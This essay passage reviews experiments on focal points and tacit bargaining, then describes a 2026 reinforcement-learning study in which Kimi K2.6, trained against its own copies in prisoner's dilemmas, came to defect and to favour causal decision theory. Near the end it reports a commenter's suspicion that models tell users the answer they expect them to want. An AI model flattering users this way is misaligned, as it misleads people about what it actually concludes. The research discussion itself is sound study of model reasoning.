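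The experiment also can't be used to distinguish a bargain from a Schelling point, because the full game is symmetric and cooperation is the obvious deal. It does give some evidence about twins. In the version without traps, an EDT player should cooperate if it thinks its influence over the other player is above one half. The students defected 92.5% of the time, so few of them can have both reasoned this way and thought they had that much influence over a fellow student.

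### Schelling points when interests conflict

Schelling points are easier to study in games where two players only have to match, because neither is tempted to break a deal. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between X and Y without communicating, and paid them only if they chose the same letter. In one version, each player got $5 for matching on either letter. In the others, one player got more for matching on X, and the other got more, by the same amount, for matching on Y. The figures are from a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

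| Payoffs for matching | Players who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

X stood out when the payoffs were equal, but a difference of 10 cents removed its advantage. Players would have matched more often by tossing coins, which would give them a 50% chance. When the difference was 10 cents, the players X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. When it was $1 or $5, most players in both roles chose the letter that favoured them. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead about each other, instead of looking for an equilibrium. Tripling the payoffs in a later experiment didn't help.

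Alice and Bob have a conflict of this kind over *x*, so the result is some evidence against the view that they would settle on whatever amount stands out. But people coordinate better when the game looks more like an ordinary division of property. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed players a board with two valuable discs. Each player secretly claimed one or both, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. In some games each player's base had one disc near it, and in others each disc was equally far from both bases. The distances didn't affect the payoffs.

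| Values of the discs | Share of the money earned when each player had a near disc | Share earned when neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Here the clue still helped when one disc was worth 20% more than the other, but made no significant difference when one was worth ten times as much. Bargaining theory can't explain why distance mattered at all. These results support the Schelling point account, but also suggest that a clue works less well the more the players disagree.

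To find out why, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, separated inequality from conflict of interest. In their game, both ways of matching give the larger payoff to the same player, so the players are unequal but have no reason to disagree about which way to match. They matched more often than players with opposed interests, even when one got 17 and the other 4. Conflict of interest was therefore a bigger obstacle than inequality. The guard and the inmate are also unequal but prefer the same kind of cooperation, while Alice and Bob have opposed interests. Yet inequality reduced cooperation in Croson's experiment. Players who resent inequality in a prisoner's dilemma can defect to reduce the other's payoff, whereas in the pizza night game they can only refuse to match, which leaves both with nothing.

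In a card game that Isoni and colleagues review, the clue to how to divide the money was the number of aces each player contributed. Mehta and colleagues (1992) dealt two players four aces between them, which together were worth £10, and had each silently demand a share. Neither player's aces were worth anything alone, so a bargaining formula based on payoffs gives each player £5 however the aces are divided. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When the split was three to one, only about half did. A third of the players with one ace demanded £2.50, while 12% of those with three demanded £7.50 and 24% demanded £6. Many of the players with three aces seem to have compromised between an equal split and one in proportion to the aces.

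Singling out a player can work even better. Cooper and colleagues (1993) used a game with two good outcomes, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. When the first player could also quit and leave both with 100 points, pairs reached that outcome 63% of the time. Quitting was worse for both players than either good outcome, and the option gave neither a bargaining advantage, but it drew attention to the first player. Having the first player choose first, without revealing the choice, had almost the same effect.

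The effect of other clues depends on who the players are. Jackson and Xing (2014) found that without a special label, players in the United States and India mostly chose an equal outcome over two unequal ones. The Indian players were more likely to choose an unequal outcome when the experimenters highlighted it, while the Americans responded more to highlighting of the equal outcome. Two people may therefore see the same clue and expect different things from each other. Copies of one program should at least notice the same clues, although their roles might lead them to interpret those clues differently.

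### When people can talk

Cooper and colleagues also let the first player send a non-binding message, and pairs then reached that player's favourite outcome 96% of the time. A message works well in such a game because once the second player believes it, following it is in both players' interests. It wouldn't work between selfish CDT agents in the transfer game, because Bob would want Alice to believe his promise but would have no reason to keep it.

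Alvin Roth and colleagues tested the Nash solution in experiments. Two players had a fixed time to divide 100 lottery tickets, and if they failed to agree, both got nothing. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. Because of scale invariance, the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are. When each player knew only their own prize, they often agreed on 50 each. When both players knew both prizes, they often divided the tickets to equalise their expected winnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, for instance, this would mean 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the second.

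The players' information wouldn't have mattered if they had followed Nash's formula, so equality itself seems to have guided them. But we can't tell whether equality stood out as a solution or the players preferred it. The same problem affects experiments on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. An equal split is often the most common offer, and people often reject offers below 20%. These rejections resemble the policy of refusing unfair deals, but they could also come from anger or a dislike of inequality.

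In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players had 90 seconds to negotiate over the discs on the board and could see each other's current claims. They rarely left money unclaimed. Among the deals that used all the money, they tended to pick one of the least unequal, and the positions of the discs mainly influenced who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. If Alice and Bob behaved like this with an enforceable contract, they would probably choose *x* = $3, and other clues would have little effect.

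Without a contract and with influences of 0.5, they wouldn't keep that deal. The experiment doesn't show what people do in that situation, because once two players had agreed who would take which disc, neither could gain by claiming the other's as well. *Essays on Bargaining and Coordination Games* (Dickert, 2016) describes another experiment, in which players invested money and then claimed the objects they had bought. They paid little attention to where the objects were, and seemed to want shares in proportion to their investments. In the transfer game, only Alice's payment creates extra money, so people might disagree about whether that entitles her to more than half of it.

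### Training a language model against its copies

Experiments can use real copies of a language model, but not of a person. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model made by Moonshot AI. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well.

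Each of the 32 training prompts described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of it reading the same prompt. In one, two market stalls could hold their prices or slash them. In another, the model had to write a haiku, and any mention of a river counted as cooperation. Each player gained 1 point for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. A lone cooperator lost 1 point, while the lone defector gained 2 points in half of the prompts and 10 in the rest.

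For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 responses and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They then trained the model towards responses that scored above the group's average and away from those that scored below it. They repeated this for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour had settled.

This training method rewards defection whatever the others do. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperates and defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points. A cooperator then scores 0.8 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1), while a defector scores 1.8 (0.9 × 2). Defection therefore becomes more common, even though this leaves the whole group worse off. Like a CDT agent, the method compares the two acts while holding everyone else's choices fixed.

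In a sample response from the start of training, Kimi reasoned about the market stall prompt that its copy would reach the same conclusion, and it held its price. By the last training step, it still noted that the copy would reason in the same way, but it cut its price because doing so was better whatever the copy did.

The change spread beyond the training games. When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times for the correct decision theory, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory, includes 130 that measure a model's attitudes. On these, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others were about predictors, games with several parties,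 or abstract questions.

The researchers think that training strengthened the reasoning that led to defection, and that Kimi then applied this reasoning elsewhere. They chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. The effect also depends on how the training assigns rewards. Rewarding a team for its total score would favour cooperation in the standard dilemma. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader pointed out that the result would also change if the copies shared the same random choices and so always acted alike.

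The experiment bears on whether copies would keep a deal, but it doesn't help us choose between the bargaining and Schelling point accounts, because all the games were symmetric and the copies couldn't talk. If training removed all of Alice's and Bob's perceived influence, they wouldn't keep any deal in the transfer game, even if they were exact copies and agreed on a fair *x*.

### Do a model's choices reveal its decision theory?

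A model that defects against a copy may still follow EDT rather than CDT. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can have the same probability of cooperating and still act differently. Suppose Kimi considers every value of its own probability equally likely. If it cooperates, it should raise its estimate to two thirds, and if it defects, it should lower it to one third. The difference between these estimates, one third, is its perceived influence over the copy. In the prompts where a lone defector gains 2 points, an EDT agent needs an influence above one half to cooperate, so it would defect. If Kimi already knew its exact probability, it would have no influence.

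In the prompts with a 10-point temptation, even an agent choosing one policy for both copies would sometimes defect. If each copy independently cooperates with probability *p*, each expects 9*p* − 8*p*² points. This is highest when *p* is about 56%, at about 2.5 points each, compared with 1 point each if both always cooperate. A UDT agent that could randomise reliably would therefore defect about 44% of the time. Only a model that defects every time, as Kimi was trained to do, would look clearly different from such an agent.

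A model's statements about decision theory may be just as hard to interpret. After training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many people favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi never answered yes. In its reasoning, it often concluded that LessWrong is right and cooperation is rational.

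Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. They may have worked out which theory is right, but there are other possible explanations. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an essay on models' philosophical opinions, suggests that the people who rate responses during training may prefer views that sound thoughtful and cooperative. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models give the answer they expect the user to want, since someone who asks about FDT is probably sympathetic to it. On this view, a model can play many characters with different opinions, and there may be no single decision theory behind all of them.
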